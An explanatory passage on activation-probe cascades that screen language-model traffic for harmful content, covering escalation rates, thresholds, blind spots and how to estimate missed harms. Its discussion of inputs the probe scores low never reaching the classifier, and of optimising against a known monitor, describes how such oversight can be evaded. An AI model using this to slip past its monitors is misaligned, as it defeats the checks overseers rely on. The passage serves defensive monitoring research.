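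In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system from *Constitutional Classifiers++* on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without letting it block anything. Its probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the complete system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges. In a million exchanges, that is about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals. If 100 of the million were harmful, at least 400 of the 500 refusals would be mistakes.

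For escalated exchanges, the system adds the probe's score to the classifier's with nearly equal weight. The probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than a second text classifier's did, so adding them corrected more errors than adding the second classifier's. Activations may contain information that a text classifier doesn't use, some of which survives when the probe reduces them to one number per token.

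Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. They accept prompts below the lower threshold, flag those above the higher one and send the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, although the uncertainty was large. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also lists activation probes first, as "layer 0" of the monitoring of the company's internal agents, followed by a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent.

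A cascade can recover part of what one direction loses, because the probe can use a low threshold. In the whitened model with ten types of harm at right angles, the equal-weight direction kept a shift of 1.58 for each type and caught 23% of harmful inputs at a 1% false positive rate. A probe using the same direction would pass 49% of harmful inputs to the next stage if it escalated 5.5% of benign traffic.

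But the classifier never receives messages that the probe scores low. If a novel harm doesn't shift activations along the probe's direction, only 5.5% of cases reach the classifier, the same share as for benign messages. Improving the classifier can't help with the other 94.5%. Cunningham and colleagues found that using a low-compute probe could reduce the compute a cascade needs more than tenfold with little loss of performance, but they warn that this may not hold for attacks that the probe reliably scores low. People who know about a monitor can weaken it by optimising against it.

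### Harms that nobody counts

Developers can measure how much live traffic a monitor escalates and refuses, but not how much harm it misses, because nobody reviews most low-scoring messages. They therefore estimate recall using known attacks or traffic labelled by a language model.

These collections differ from ordinary traffic. About 45% of the deployment sessions in the test set of Alfano and colleagues contain harm, which is probably far more than in typical use. A language model labelled the data by answering policy questions, and the test excluded passages where its answers led to conflicting conclusions. Those passages may be the hardest to judge. The test may also have counted some correct detections as false alarms, because when the researchers inspected passages that the probe had flagged but that were labelled benign, many seemed to contain real harm.

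When Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that an automated red-teamer had made on Beam, the share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested still had at least one successful attempt that went unflagged. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so the test doesn't show how well the probe would resist attacks adapted to it. Red-teamers also look for the harms they were asked to produce. In about 198,000 attempts on the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, they found one serious vulnerability involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but this result is little evidence about other harms.

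Developers could estimate what they miss by reviewing a random sample of the messages that the monitor did not flag, but the sample would have to be very large. If 100 messages in a million are harmful and the monitor catches 80 of them, the other 20 are among roughly 990,000 unflagged messages. Reviewers would have to read about 50,000 messages on average to find one, and about 150,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every harmful message they read.

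Even a few confirmed cases could improve the monitor. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found that when positive examples are scarce, adding many negative examples usually works better than using equal numbers of each. The whitened model shows one possible reason. Suppose a harm shifts activations by 10 in 4,096 dimensions, and the developer has ten examples of it. With ten benign examples, errors in both averages make the mean-difference direction less accurate, and recall at 1% false positives is about 83%. A thousand benign examples remove nearly all the error from the benign average and raise recall to about 98%.
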